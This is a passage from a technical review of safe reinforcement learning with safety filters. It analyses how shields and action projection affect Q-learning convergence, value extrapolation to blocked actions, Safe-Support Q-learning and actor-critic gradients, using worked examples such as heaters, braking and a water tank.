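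One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode and so cut off future rewards. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected total cost of violations.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

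On Goal, the agents with either filter earned about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less within 100,000 steps but caught up with longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than those with the value-based filter or no filter. CPO earned little within 150,000 steps. After it converged, it earned about as much as the agents with the value-based filter or no filter, but still less than the agent with the rollout-based filter.

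Oh and colleagues suggest that the rollout-based filter helped on Circle because driving fast near the wall often leads to collisions, and the filter spared the agent this unproductive exploration. Krasowski and colleagues found that agents with safety filters converged about as fast as the baselines or faster. The theorem doesn't predict this because it covers only the eventual return, not the speed of learning.

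The comparison has some weaknesses. The fallback controller had already trained for 2 million steps, which the training budgets don't include, and the violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's threshold by running the experiment with several settings and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations. They also state that all methods had networks of equal capacity, but their appendix lists layers of 256 units for SAC and 64 for CPO. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAC is therefore more informative than the one with CPO.

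Neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter made mistakes because its network only approximated the safe set. The rollout-based filter was safe, but it rejected any proposed action after which the learned fallback couldn't stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better controller could have kept the car safe. The experiments also didn't use tabular Q-learning or compare Q-values with the returns that followed. They show that filtering can be compatible with good performance in two tasks, but they don't test whether Q-learning converges to the correct values behind a perfect filter, so the evidence for convergence comes from the proof.

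### Why projection can still disrupt Q-learning

Gros and colleagues concluded that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, while Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter, including one that projects, does not reduce long-run performance. Both are right because their agents learn from different data.

In both cases, the agent proposes the action with the highest Q-value, and the filter replaces it if it is unsafe. Gros and colleagues consider a Q-function learned only from safe states and actions, so its values for unsafe actions come from extrapolation or initial values. Oh and colleagues instead store the proposed action with the reward that follows, so an unsafe proposal gets the value of the action that replaces it.

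In the heater example, the agent described by Gros and colleagues may keep proposing the unsafe setting (2, 0) forever, because it never records what follows that proposal. The agent described by Oh and colleagues does record it, so it learns to propose (1, 0.8), the best safe setting.

Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues as one source of the common view that hard safety constraints limit performance. The theorem from Oh and colleagues doesn't refute the finding from Gros and colleagues, which concerned policies learned without accounting for the projection. An agent that stores its proposed actions doesn't need to be told that a filter exists, because the rewards it stores already include the filter's effect.

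Storing proposals and using the restricted update lead to the same best safe policy, so the choice between them depends mainly on the filter. The restricted update suits filters that can list the safe actions or search among them. If the filter can only test and replace an action, storing proposals is suitable, but it needs extra data because of action aliasing.

### How new is the result?

Oh and colleagues say their proof is the first to show that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce long-run performance, and they repeat this claim in the version published in July 2026. Much of the argument is older, however. Alshiekh and colleagues had already combined the shield and the environment into one decision process and inferred convergence. They also proved that their shield blocks an action only if the coarse model allows a later violation that the agent could not prevent. If the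 model is exact, the states from which the agent can win the game form the largest safe set, so the shield meets the definition of a perfect filter.

Hunt and colleagues went further, stating that learning converges to the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues reply that neither Hunt and colleagues nor Markgraf and colleagues, in their result for projection, characterise the largest safe set. This matters because "the best safe policy" in Hunt and colleagues' theorem means the best policy that a given safety check accepts, so a better safe policy may exist if the check is too strict.

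The gap is small, though. If the check accepts exactly the actions in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, the argument of Hunt and colleagues already gives the best policy among those that use only these actions. Oh and colleagues also prove that no other policy can stay safe with certainty from every state in $\Omega^*$, and they cover continuous actions, any fixed replacement rule and policies that are only nearly optimal. Their 2026 paper is therefore the first of these to combine all the parts in one general theorem, but the idea that a filter can be part of the environment without preventing convergence is at least eight years older.

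### Filters that forbid too much

Most real filters use a smaller safe set than the largest possible one. Let $B(s)$ be the set of actions that such a filter can return in state $s$, and suppose that it leaves these actions unchanged. The filtered values then solve

$$V_B(s) = \max_{u \in B(s)} \Big\{ r(s,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_B(s') \mid s,u\big] \Big\}$$

This is the Bellman equation for policies that choose only from $B(s)$. Q-learning converges to the correct values for those policies, so the estimates aren't biased. However, the best of those policies may earn less reward than the best safe policy.

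In the water tank example, the shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres because its coarse model assumes that inflow can reach 2 litres per second. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5, opening the valve for three seconds would raise the level to at most 98.5 litres, which is safe. The shield is as permissive as its model allows, but the model is too pessimistic. An agent trained with this shield learns the correct values for a tank whose valve never opens above 93 litres.

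We can bound the loss. Suppose that in every state the filter protects, it allows at least one action whose safe value is within $\delta$ of the best. Choosing that action costs at most $\delta$ now, and the same holds at each later step, so

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) - V_B(s) \ \le\ \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the total loss is at most 1. A filter can therefore block many actions and reduce the return only slightly, if it always leaves a good alternative. The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of the lost return, because blocking even one action can reduce the return greatly if that action is the only way to reach a large reward.

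To recover this loss, the engineer has to make the filter more permissive, for example by using a more accurate model, and then continue training so the values reflect the new set of actions.

### The filter has to stay on

The values learned in the filtered MDP are correct only while the filter is running. In the earlier example, proposing fast and proposing slow in B have the same value, so the agent may settle on either. If someone removes the filter after training, an agent that settled on fast will take the unsafe action.

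Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay active after learning, even if the agent was punished for unsafe actions during training, because punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Oh and colleagues likewise recommend deploying the policy with the filter used in training.

Replacing the filter with another safe one can also reduce the return. Suppose B has another safe action, stopping, with a reward of 0, and the new filter replaces fast with stopping rather than with slow. An agent that proposes fast now gets 0 instead of the 1 in its table. The system stays safe, but the agent learned its values under the old filter and has to relearn the outcomes of its unsafe proposals.

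## What values does a network give to actions that are never tried?

The convergence proofs for the restricted update and for stored proposals assume a table, in which updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network computes every Q-value from one shared set of weights, so training on a safe action also changes the values of unsafe ones. If the software records only executed actions, the network's value for an action the agent never executes is an extrapolation.

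Suppose that in the braking example, gentler braking earns more, and each safe rate, from 2.85 to 5, has a value of 7 minus the rate. A network fitted to these values may extend the trend and assign a value of 7 to coasting (a rate of 0), although coasting leads to a crash. The maximum over all rates is then 7, while the best safe value is 4.15, so the learning target is too high by 0.9 × 2.85, or about 2.6. Initializing the values of the unsafe rates to 0 would prevent this error in a table, but not in a network, because training on the safe rates also changes the network's values for the unsafe ones.

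*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézenec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) describes a similar error in a network that estimates how many steps a system needs to return to safety. The correct number jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible. A neural network is a continuous function and can't reproduce this jump, so it tends to rate some unrecoverable states as safe.

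### Why the errors don't correct themselves

Extrapolation errors would cause overestimates even if they were as often negative as positive, because taking the maximum favors the positive ones. Suppose one safe action is correctly valued at 1, and each unsafe action is equally likely to be estimated at 3 or −1. With one unsafe action, the maximum averages 2. With four, at least one estimate is 3 in 15 cases out of 16, and the average rises to about 2.9. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this effect from Jensen's inequality and notes that errors may vary far more for actions with little data.

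The overestimate then spreads to earlier states through their learning targets, and it can also reinforce itself. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that raising the values of nearby actions can raise the overestimated value too, because the network is smooth.

These papers are about offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. An agent that can act usually corrects such errors by trying the overestimated action, getting a worse result than it predicted and lowering the value. *For SALE* (2023) gives this as the reason researchers don't usually consider extrapolation a problem in online learning. But a safety filter stops the agent from trying unsafe actions, so if the software records only executed actions, the agent is in the same position as an offline learner for those unsafe actions, however long it trains.

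Storing the agent's proposed actions restores the correction, because it gives the agent data on the unsafe ones. The agent still gets no data on states that the filter keeps it out of. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* identifies near-collision states as the main gap. This missing data does little harm to the learning targets while the filter is on, because those states don't occur as next states either.

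### How values can grow without limit

Off-policy learning with shared weights can also be unstable. Suppose there is one state, every reward is 0, and the filter replaces action 2 with action 1. All correct values are 0. The "network" has a single weight $w$, with $Q(1) = w$ and $Q(2) = 2w$. If $w$ is positive, the maximum over both actions is $2w$, and an update for the executed action gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(0.9 \times 2w - w) = (1 + 0.8\alpha)\,w$$

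With a step size of 0.1, each update raises $w$ by 8%, so 100 updates multiply it by about 2,200. If a table started with the values 0.01 and 0.02, the value of action 1 would settle at 0.018. The Bellman operator is still a contraction, but fitting the network undoes its effect, because raising the value of action 1 also raises the value of action 2.

Restricting the maximum to action 1 changes the target to $0.9w$, so $w$ shrinks to zero. Storing proposals multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.4\alpha$ each time the agent proposes action 2, so for small step sizes $w$ shrinks only if action 2 makes up more than two thirds of the proposals. A greedy agent meets this condition, but one that picks its proposals evenly at random does not.

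The restricted update is the simplest remedy for extrapolation to unsafe actions, but it doesn't guarantee convergence with a network. The same growth can occur between two states whose values share a weight, even if every action is safe. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) reports that Q-learning methods often fail on fixed data from another policy, and that training never directly reduces the errors at untried actions.

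Implicit Q-learning, the method used in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, avoids untried actions without a list of the safe ones. A second network estimates a state value $V(s)$ by minimising

$$\ell_\tau(z) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[z<0]\big|\, z^2, \qquad z = Q(s,u) - V(s)$$

over executed actions $u$. With $\tau$ above 0.5, the loss is larger when $V$ is too low than when it is too high, so $V$ moves towards the best executed action. If two actions worth 1 and 3 are equally common and $\tau$ is 0.9, $V$ is 2.8. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the data, $V$ falls to 2. The method therefore replaces an overestimate with an underestimate that depends on how often the agent took each action.

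### Too much data at the edge of the safe set

Projection also distorts the data on safe actions. Gros and colleagues show that projecting a random policy gives a distribution with a "Dirac-like" concentration on the boundary of the safe set. The concentration is even greater at corners, because if the safe set is a two-dimensional box, every proposal that exceeds the same two limits ends up at the corner where they meet.

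When Q-values are stored in a table, uneven data affects only the speed of learning. But a network minimises its average error over the data, so common actions have more influence on what it learns. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) lists this weighting as a cause of poor value estimates even when there is enough data.

In the braking example, the eleven proposals are equally likely, and 6/11 of the executed actions are at the boundary, 2.85. Suppose the correct value is $-(u-4)^2$, which is highest at a rate of 4, and the network can represent only a straight line. If all six executed rates counted equally, the best-fitting line would be off by 0.48 at 2.85 and by 0.60 at 4. When each rate is weighted by how often it is executed, the error falls to 0.15 at 2.85 but rises to 0.68 at 4. Both lines slope upwards, so the agent would brake at a rate of 5 either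 way. A larger network could fit all six points, and the weighting would then matter only until training had converged.

The programmer can correct uneven weights by sampling interior actions more often. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that reweighting can't replace missing data, so it doesn't help with unsafe actions.

### An extra loss for forbidden actions

An early response was to train the network to give forbidden actions low values. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, considered systems that reject a forbidden action, leave the state unchanged and give a reward of 0, which is equivalent to a filter that replaces unsafe actions with doing nothing. The correct filtered value of a forbidden action is then $\gamma \max_b Q(s,b)$, which is only 1% below the best value if $\gamma$ is 0.99. A table can represent this difference easily,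 but a deep Q-network needs a lot of data to learn it, and meanwhile the agent keeps proposing forbidden actions.

Seurin and colleagues therefore added a "frontier loss" to the usual one. For a forbidden action $a^-$ and the set $\mathcal{V}_s$ of allowed actions, it is

$$J_F = Q(s,a^-) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{V}_s} \big[\, Q(s,a) - m \,\big]$$

Reducing the frontier loss pushes the forbidden action's value below the lowest value among the allowed actions by a margin $m$, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The published algorithm squares the difference and applies the loss only when the forbidden action's value exceeds the lowest allowed value by more than $m$. The frontier loss had a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary loss a weight of 1. A second network learned from past rejections which actions each state allows.

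This loss makes some values less accurate. Suppose the best allowed action is worth 1, the worst allowed action 0.5 and a forbidden action 0.99. If both losses are squared errors, the forbidden and the worst allowed action are equally common in the data, and training adjusts both values, the forbidden action's value settles at about 0.84 and the worst allowed action's at about 0.65. The forbidden action still has the higher value, and the worst allowed action is overvalued. The best action keeps its value of 1, so the maximum in the learning target is still correct in this example.

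The first test was a grid world seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had 15 actions, and the colour of each room determined which three worked there. The ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit in only 20% of cases. It usually failed because it had learned the right actions for one room but not for the others. The second test was a text game with three rooms, seven objects and 46 possible commands, which the ordinary network solved about half the time. In both tests, agents trained with the extra loss succeeded more often and proposed fewer forbidden actions. The grid world was run with five random seeds and the text game with nine.

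Seurin and colleagues did not compare the Q-values with actual returns, and they describe their pictures of well-separated Q-values as cherry-picked. They also didn't test masking with the same learned classifier. They argue that masking an allowed action by mistake can do irreversible damage, while their loss only changes its value slightly. However, because states share network weights, that change can spread to other states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that lowering an action's probability in a state where it is invalid can also suppress it in states where it is valid. That result is for policy-gradient methods, but the same risk exists in the grid world, since each action is allowed in only one kind of room.

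### Safe-Support Q-learning

The method that Lim and colleagues published in April 2026 changes the learning target instead, using the random, safe behaviour policy mentioned earlier, $\pi_b$. The programmer can write this policy by hand, train a network to imitate a controller, or fit it to a dataset of safe behaviour. The method then mixes in a small probability $\eta$ of choosing uniformly among all actions:

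$$\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_b(a \mid s) + \frac{\eta}{|A|}$$

The agent never acts on this smoothed policy. It appears only in the learning target, which rewards high Q-values but penalises distance from $\tilde\pi_b$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_\pi \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\, Q(s',a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi_b\big) \Big\}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\tilde\pi_b)$ under $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are equal, and it would be infinite if $\pi$ could choose an action to which $\tilde\pi_b$ gave no probability, which is why the method needs smoothing. The best $\pi$ is proportional to $\tilde\pi_b \exp(Q/\lambda)$, and substituting it gives a target without a maximum:

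$$y = r + \gamma \lambda \ln \sum_a \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\, \exp\!\big(Q(s',a)/\lambda\big)$$

Lim and colleagues prove that exactly one table, $Q^*_\lambda$, satisfies the corresponding Bellman equation. The earlier contraction argument still works because adding $D$ to every Q-value adds exactly $D$ to $\lambda \ln \sum(\dots)$, as it does to a maximum. They say known techniques show that the learning algorithm converges, but they omit the proof.

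### What the regularised values estimate

A unique fixed point doesn't make the method unbiased for $Q_{\text{safe}}$, because $Q^*_\lambda$ solves a different problem, in which the agent pays for departing from the behaviour policy. Suppose again that state B has a second safe action worth 3 besides slow, which is worth 1, so the correct safe value of left is 2.7. The table entry for fast keeps its initial value. With $\eta = 0.1$, the value of left converges to:

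| $\lambda$ | Both safe actions equally likely, fast at 0 | Better action has probability 0.1, fast at 0 | Both safe actions equally likely, fast at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 7.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| Very large | 1.74 | 1.09 | 1.98 |

The headings show the probabilities under $\pi_b$ before smoothing. The target approaches the average value under the smoothed behaviour policy as $\lambda$ grows, and the ordinary maximum over all actions, including fast, as $\lambda$ shrinks. A small $\lambda$ therefore gives nearly correct values when the entry for fast is low, but brings back the original bias when that entry is high.

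If the smoothing covered only safe actions, the error would always be downwards, and we could bound it. When the best safe action has probability at least $p$ in every state, each target loses at most $\gamma\lambda \ln(1/p)$ at the next step, so the total error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma \lambda \ln(1/p)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is about 0.62. However, smoothing over only the safe actions needs the same list of actions as the restricted update.

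The theorem also describes a table in which every entry satisfies the Bellman equation, including those for unsafe actions. In this example, going fast gives a reward of 10. With $\lambda = 1$ and both safe actions equally likely, $Q^*_\lambda$ therefore assigns left a value of 5.95, and the corresponding optimal policy goes fast in B 98.5% of the time. An agent that never goes fast doesn't learn about this reward. If its entry for fast stays at 0, the policy goes fast 0.3% of the time, so safety still isn't guaranteed.

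### Extracting a policy for continuous actions

With continuous actions, the sum in the target becomes an integral, which Lim and colleagues approximate with $N$ actions sampled from the smoothed behaviour policy. This makes the target too low on average, because the logarithm of a sample average tends to underestimate the logarithm of the true average. More samples reduce the error. With $N = 1$, the target is $r$ plus the discounted Q-value of one sampled action, as if $\lambda$ were infinite.

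After training the Q-network, they freeze it and fit a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu_\phi(s)$ to the theoretical optimum. If the behaviour policy is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_b(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_M$, the loss is the average over states $s$ and random noise $w$ of

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\phi(s) + w - \mu_b(s) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_M^2} - \frac{Q(s,\,\mu_\phi(s)+w)}{\lambda}$$

The first term keeps the policy near the behaviour policy, and the second moves it towards higher Q-values. For a single action dimension in which $Q$ has a constant slope $g$, the best mean is $\mu_b + \sigma_M^2 g/\lambda$. With $\sigma_M = 0.2$, $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the mean moves 0.4, or two standard deviations, from $\mu_b$, and the loss has no term that stops it at the edge of the safe set. This step also samples states from a Gaussian distribution rather than from the agent's experience,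 so the Q-network may have had no data on some of them.

### Results on FrozenLake and CartPole

FrozenLake is a grid of 16 squares with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for falling into a hole. Lim and colleagues trained their method and ordinary Q-learning on data from the same safe behaviour policies. Both learned to outperform the behaviour policy, but the new method learned faster and varied less. They also report that ordinary Q-learning overestimated values near the holes, but it is doubtful that this shows bias. Because the unsafe entries stayed at 0 and no reward was negative, ordinary Q-learning should converge to the correct safe values here. The new method's lower values may reflect its regularisation.

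In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. An episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues counted any tilt above 9 degrees as unsafe. The six test cases combined discrete or continuous actions with different behaviour policies, which either imitated a standard controller or came from a dataset of the controller's safe runs. The baselines were an ordinary deep Q-network and several offline methods. These included conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions outside the data, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which chooses only actions similar to those in the data. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

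With discrete actions, the new method reached the best possible performance, while most baselines failed or were unstable. With continuous actions and an imitated controller, it learned steadily. It performed poorly in both continuous cases that used a dataset, and some baselines did better. Lim and colleagues attribute this poor performance to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy.

They also compared the highest Q-value in a state with the return that the greedy policy then earned. The two agreed closely in four of the six cases, but not in the two continuous cases based on a dataset. This comparison measures value errors more directly than most experiments on filters do. The agreement suggests that regularisation did little harm in those four cases, perhaps because the controller behind the behaviour policy could already balance the pole. They do not report the values of $\lambda$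 and $\eta$ they used, so it is hard to predict the error on a task where the behaviour policy is much worse than the best safe one.

Among agents that reached a return of 500, those trained with the new method had the smallest maximum pole angles in all six cases, and almost always the lowest share of episodes above 9 degrees. The experiments did not include the restricted update, which leaves unsafe actions out of the maximum, so they don't show whether the regularised target is better than that update.

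## What does projection do to actor-critic methods?

Actor-critic methods avoid the costly search for the best continuous action by training a network, the actor, to output an action directly. If an actor with parameters $\theta$ outputs the action $\mu_\theta(s)$, the learning target for the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu_\theta(s'))$$

and the actor's parameters follow the gradient of the expected return $J$:

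$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_u Q(s,u)\big], \qquad u = \mu_\theta(s)$$

The actor uses the slope of the critic's value estimate at its current action to move towards actions with higher estimated value. Neither the actor's update nor the critic's takes a maximum over actions, so the critic estimates the values of the current actor's policy. These values approach the optimal values only if the actor approaches the best policy.

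Some actors output a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ instead of a single action. Their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \mathrm{Adv}(s,a)\big]$$

The first factor, the score, points towards parameters that make the action more likely. The second, the advantage, is the action's Q-value minus the average value of the state, so actions that did better than average become more likely.

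A projection filter sits between the actor and the environment, so each factor in the policy gradient could use either the proposed action or the executed one. Gros and colleagues, who advise against projection in Q-learning, show which choices make the gradient estimate unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient of the filtered agent's return.

### Removing the blocked directions

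For a deterministic actor, the executed action is $\phi(s,\mu_\theta(s))$, and the chain rule adds a factor for the filter:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, M(s)\, \nabla_u Q(s,u)\big], \qquad u = \phi(s,\mu_\theta(s))$$

The matrix $M$ describes how the executed action moves when the proposal moves slightly. If the proposal is strictly inside the safe set, both move together and $M$ is the identity matrix. If the proposal violates a single linear constraint $n^\top u \le b$, projection gives

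$$\phi(s,a) = a - \frac{n^\top a - b}{n^\top n}\, n, \qquad M = I - \frac{n n^\top}{n^\top n}$$

Moving the proposal towards or away from the boundary doesn't change the executed action, so $M$ removes that direction and leaves movement along the boundary unchanged.

In the heater example, the first heater's limit of 1 kilowatt turns the proposal (2, 0) into (1, 0). The slope of the Q-value at (1, 0) is (2, 1.6), so more power from either heater would raise it, but the first is already at its limit. The constraint has $n = (1,0)$, and $M$ reduces the slope to (0, 1.6).

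Leaving out $M$ can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the actor has one parameter, $\theta$, and proposes $(2-\theta, \theta)$ kilowatts, so raising $\theta$ lowers the first setting and raises the second by the same amount. Starting from $\theta = 0$, the uncorrected gradient is −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, so the actor never turns the second heater on. The corrected gradient is $1.6 - 2\theta$ for $\theta$ below 1, so it starts at 1.6 and learning stops at $\theta = 0.8$. The actor then proposes (1.2, 0.8), and the filter executes (1, 0.8), the best safe action.

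The general formula also covers curved boundaries and several active constraints. Let the columns of $N$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions left free by the active constraints. Then

$$M = N\,(N^\top K N)^{-1} N^\top, \qquad K = I + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_u^2 g_i$$

where the constraints are $g_i(s,u) \le 0$ and $\lambda_i$ are their Lagrange multipliers in the projection problem. Gros and colleagues derive this by differentiating the conditions that the closest safe action must satisfy. For linear constraints, $K$ is the identity and $M = NN^\top$. Curvature changes the size of the remaining movement. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 2 from its centre, a small sideways move of the proposal moves the executed action half as far.

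Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to navigate, using SAC and a filter with an exact derivative. In an unseen environment that differed greatly from training, the full method succeeded in 61.4% of cases. Replacing the filter's derivative with the identity matrix cut the rate to 6.2%. This result comes from a single environment, so the usual effect may be smaller. The same derivative appears even without a critic. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, differentiate the reward through the environment, and the derivative of the safe action multiplies that gradient too.

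### Scoring the proposal and valuing the executed action

With a stochastic actor, the filter projects each sample. Because the executed actions pile up on the boundary of the safe set, they have no ordinary probability density there, and their score isn't trivially defined. Gros and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating the score at the proposal $a$ and the advantage at the executed action:

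$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \mathrm{Adv}(s,\phi(s,a))\big]$$

For a single decision, we can see why this is unbiased by writing the expected value as an integral over proposals:

$$\nabla_\theta \int \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,\phi(s,a))\, da = \int \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,\phi(s,a))\, da$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect only the probabilities of the proposals. The filter maps a given proposal to the same action whatever $\theta$ is, so the gradient doesn't include the filter's derivative. Subtracting the state's average value turns $Q$ into the advantage without changing the expected gradient, because the score averages to zero over proposals. The policy gradient theorem extends this to later steps.

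Gros and colleagues prove the result differently. They replace projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The executed actions then have a density, and by the change-of-variables formula, each executed action has the same score as its proposal. They then let the approximation approach exact projection.

Using the executed action in both the score and the value biases the policy gradient. Suppose the actor draws braking rates from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Rates below 2.85 are unsafe, and an executed rate $u$ is worth $7-u$. Projection raises about 80% of the proposed rates to 2.85. The correct gradient with respect to the mean is −0.20, but evaluating the score at the executed action gives −0.09 when the mean value is subtracted as a baseline. If the action has several components, the error can differ between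 them and change the gradient's direction.

PPO needs the probability of the action the actor drew, but the action executed under projection is a different one. This mismatch is a likely reason why PPO did so badly in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues when it learned from the executed actions.

The result also holds for filters based on predictive control, provided that any extra term in the filter's objective doesn't depend on $\theta$. Gros and colleagues simulated such a filter, using a deliberately inaccurate model, on a two-dimensional system that had to stay inside a circle. They tested only the correct gradient, so the simulation doesn't show how much performance would be lost with the uncorrected one.

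### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building a filter into an actor-critic method. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP, and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy.

| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The critic learns the value of | The proposed action | The executed action |
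| Next action in the critic's target | The actor's proposal | The proposal after filtering |
| Where the critic's slope is taken | At the proposal | At the executed action |
| Derivative of the filter | Learned by the critic from data | Computed and multiplied in |

Each column is consistent, but mixing columns can cause errors. For example, if the critic learns only from executed actions and the actor uses the critic's slope at an unsafe proposed action, that slope is an extrapolation.

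*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* objects that a critic trained on proposed actions learns from next states that those actions did not produce, but the objection applies only to the unfiltered environment.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values. In both, the actor proposes an action, the filter maps it to a safe one, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. The designs differ only in whether the filter is treated as part of the actor or part of the environment, so any actor earns the same return in either. An actor with the filter can also reproduce any policy that uses only safe actions, because the filter maps at least one proposal to each safe action, so restricting the search to actors with the filter doesn't lower the best return.

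For some algorithms, even the individual updates agree. A2C (advantage actor-critic) has a stochastic actor and learns only the value $V(s)$ of each state. It estimates advantages from discounted sums of the quantity

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which contains no action at all. Both designs observe the same rewards and states, and both evaluate the score at the proposal. With the same starting parameters and the same random numbers, they produce identical networks at every step. So a programmer who uses A2C gains nothing by differentiating through the filter.

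Methods with deterministic actors, such as TD3, update the actor using the critic's gradient with respect to the action. With these methods, the two designs can produce different actor updates and different final policies, even though their optimal values are the same.

### A correct gradient of zero

Markgraf and colleagues describe action aliasing geometrically. From any point on the boundary of a convex safe set, some directions lead straight out, and projection returns every proposal along them to that point. These proposals all have the same Q-value, so if the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic is flat in those directions. Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic.

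With the filter in the policy, the critic judges only executed actions and can have a steep slope at the boundary, but $M$ removes its outward component. This is the vanishing-gradient (or zero-gradient) problem. If both critics are exact, the gradients are the same:

$$Q_{\text{env}}(s,a) = Q(s,\phi(s,a)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}(s,a) = M\, \nabla_u Q(s,u)$$

In the heater example, the slope at the proposal (2, 0) is (0, 1.6) either way.

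The problem is worst when the constraints leave no free direction. Suppose the value of braking at rate $u$ is $-(u-4)^2$, the safe rates start at 2.85, and a deterministic actor proposes 1. The filter raises this to 2.85, although 4 would be better. It would also raise 1.1 to 2.85, so the gradient with respect to the proposal is zero. This gradient is unbiased, because no small change to the proposal affects the return, but the actor can stay at 1 forever. If the actor proposed 3, the gradient would be 2 and would move it toward 4.

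Random proposals help only if some of them reach the safe set. If an actor draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, about 3% of them exceed 2.85. The gradient with respect to the mean is about 0.05, so the actor can learn, but slowly. When actions have more components, a proposal can lie beyond a corner of the safe set, where several constraints block movement at once.

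Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this for one fixed state of a quadrotor. They trained critics on randomly chosen actions, then trained a deterministic policy for 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe set, and even their projections missed the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, there was no improvement in the outward direction.

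In practice, the two designs aren't equally affected. The computed derivative $M$ always removes the outward direction, whereas a learned critic is only approximately flat, and its errors may give the actor a slope that leads back to the safe set. An inaccurate critic can therefore be an advantage, but its errors aren't guaranteed to point the right way.

Replacement by a fixed fallback action is harsher than projection, since the executed action doesn't depend on the unsafe proposal at all. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose blending the two actions instead:

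$$u = (1-\lambda(s))\,a + \lambda(s)\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises with the risk in the current state. The derivative of the blended action with respect to the proposal is $1-\lambda$, which is zero only when the fallback has full control. In the braking example with a fallback rate of 5, a weight of 0.57 maps proposals from 0 to 5 onto the safe rates from 2.85 to 5. Different proposals therefore lead to different outcomes, and the gradient is reduced to 43% of its size. But the blend also changes safe proposals, and a weight below 0.57 would let some unsafe actions through. Cao and colleagues choose the weight to keep the probability of an unsafe action below a tolerance and add hard checks where needed.

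They also warn that action aliasing may bias the value estimates, but this doesn't happen with a fixed filter and an exact critic.

### Why an override penalty can leave the optimum unchanged

A common remedy for a flat critic is to penalise unsafe proposals, which, as noted earlier, doesn't bias the values of safe actions in a table with a perfect filter. To prove this for any perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, let $h(s,a)$ be the penalty, which is zero for safe proposals and at least zero for unsafe ones. The optimal values of proposals become

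$$Q_h(s,a) = Q_{\text{safe}}(s,\phi(s,a)) - h(s,a)$$

To check this, we can put the formula into the Bellman equation. The maximum over proposals in the next state is

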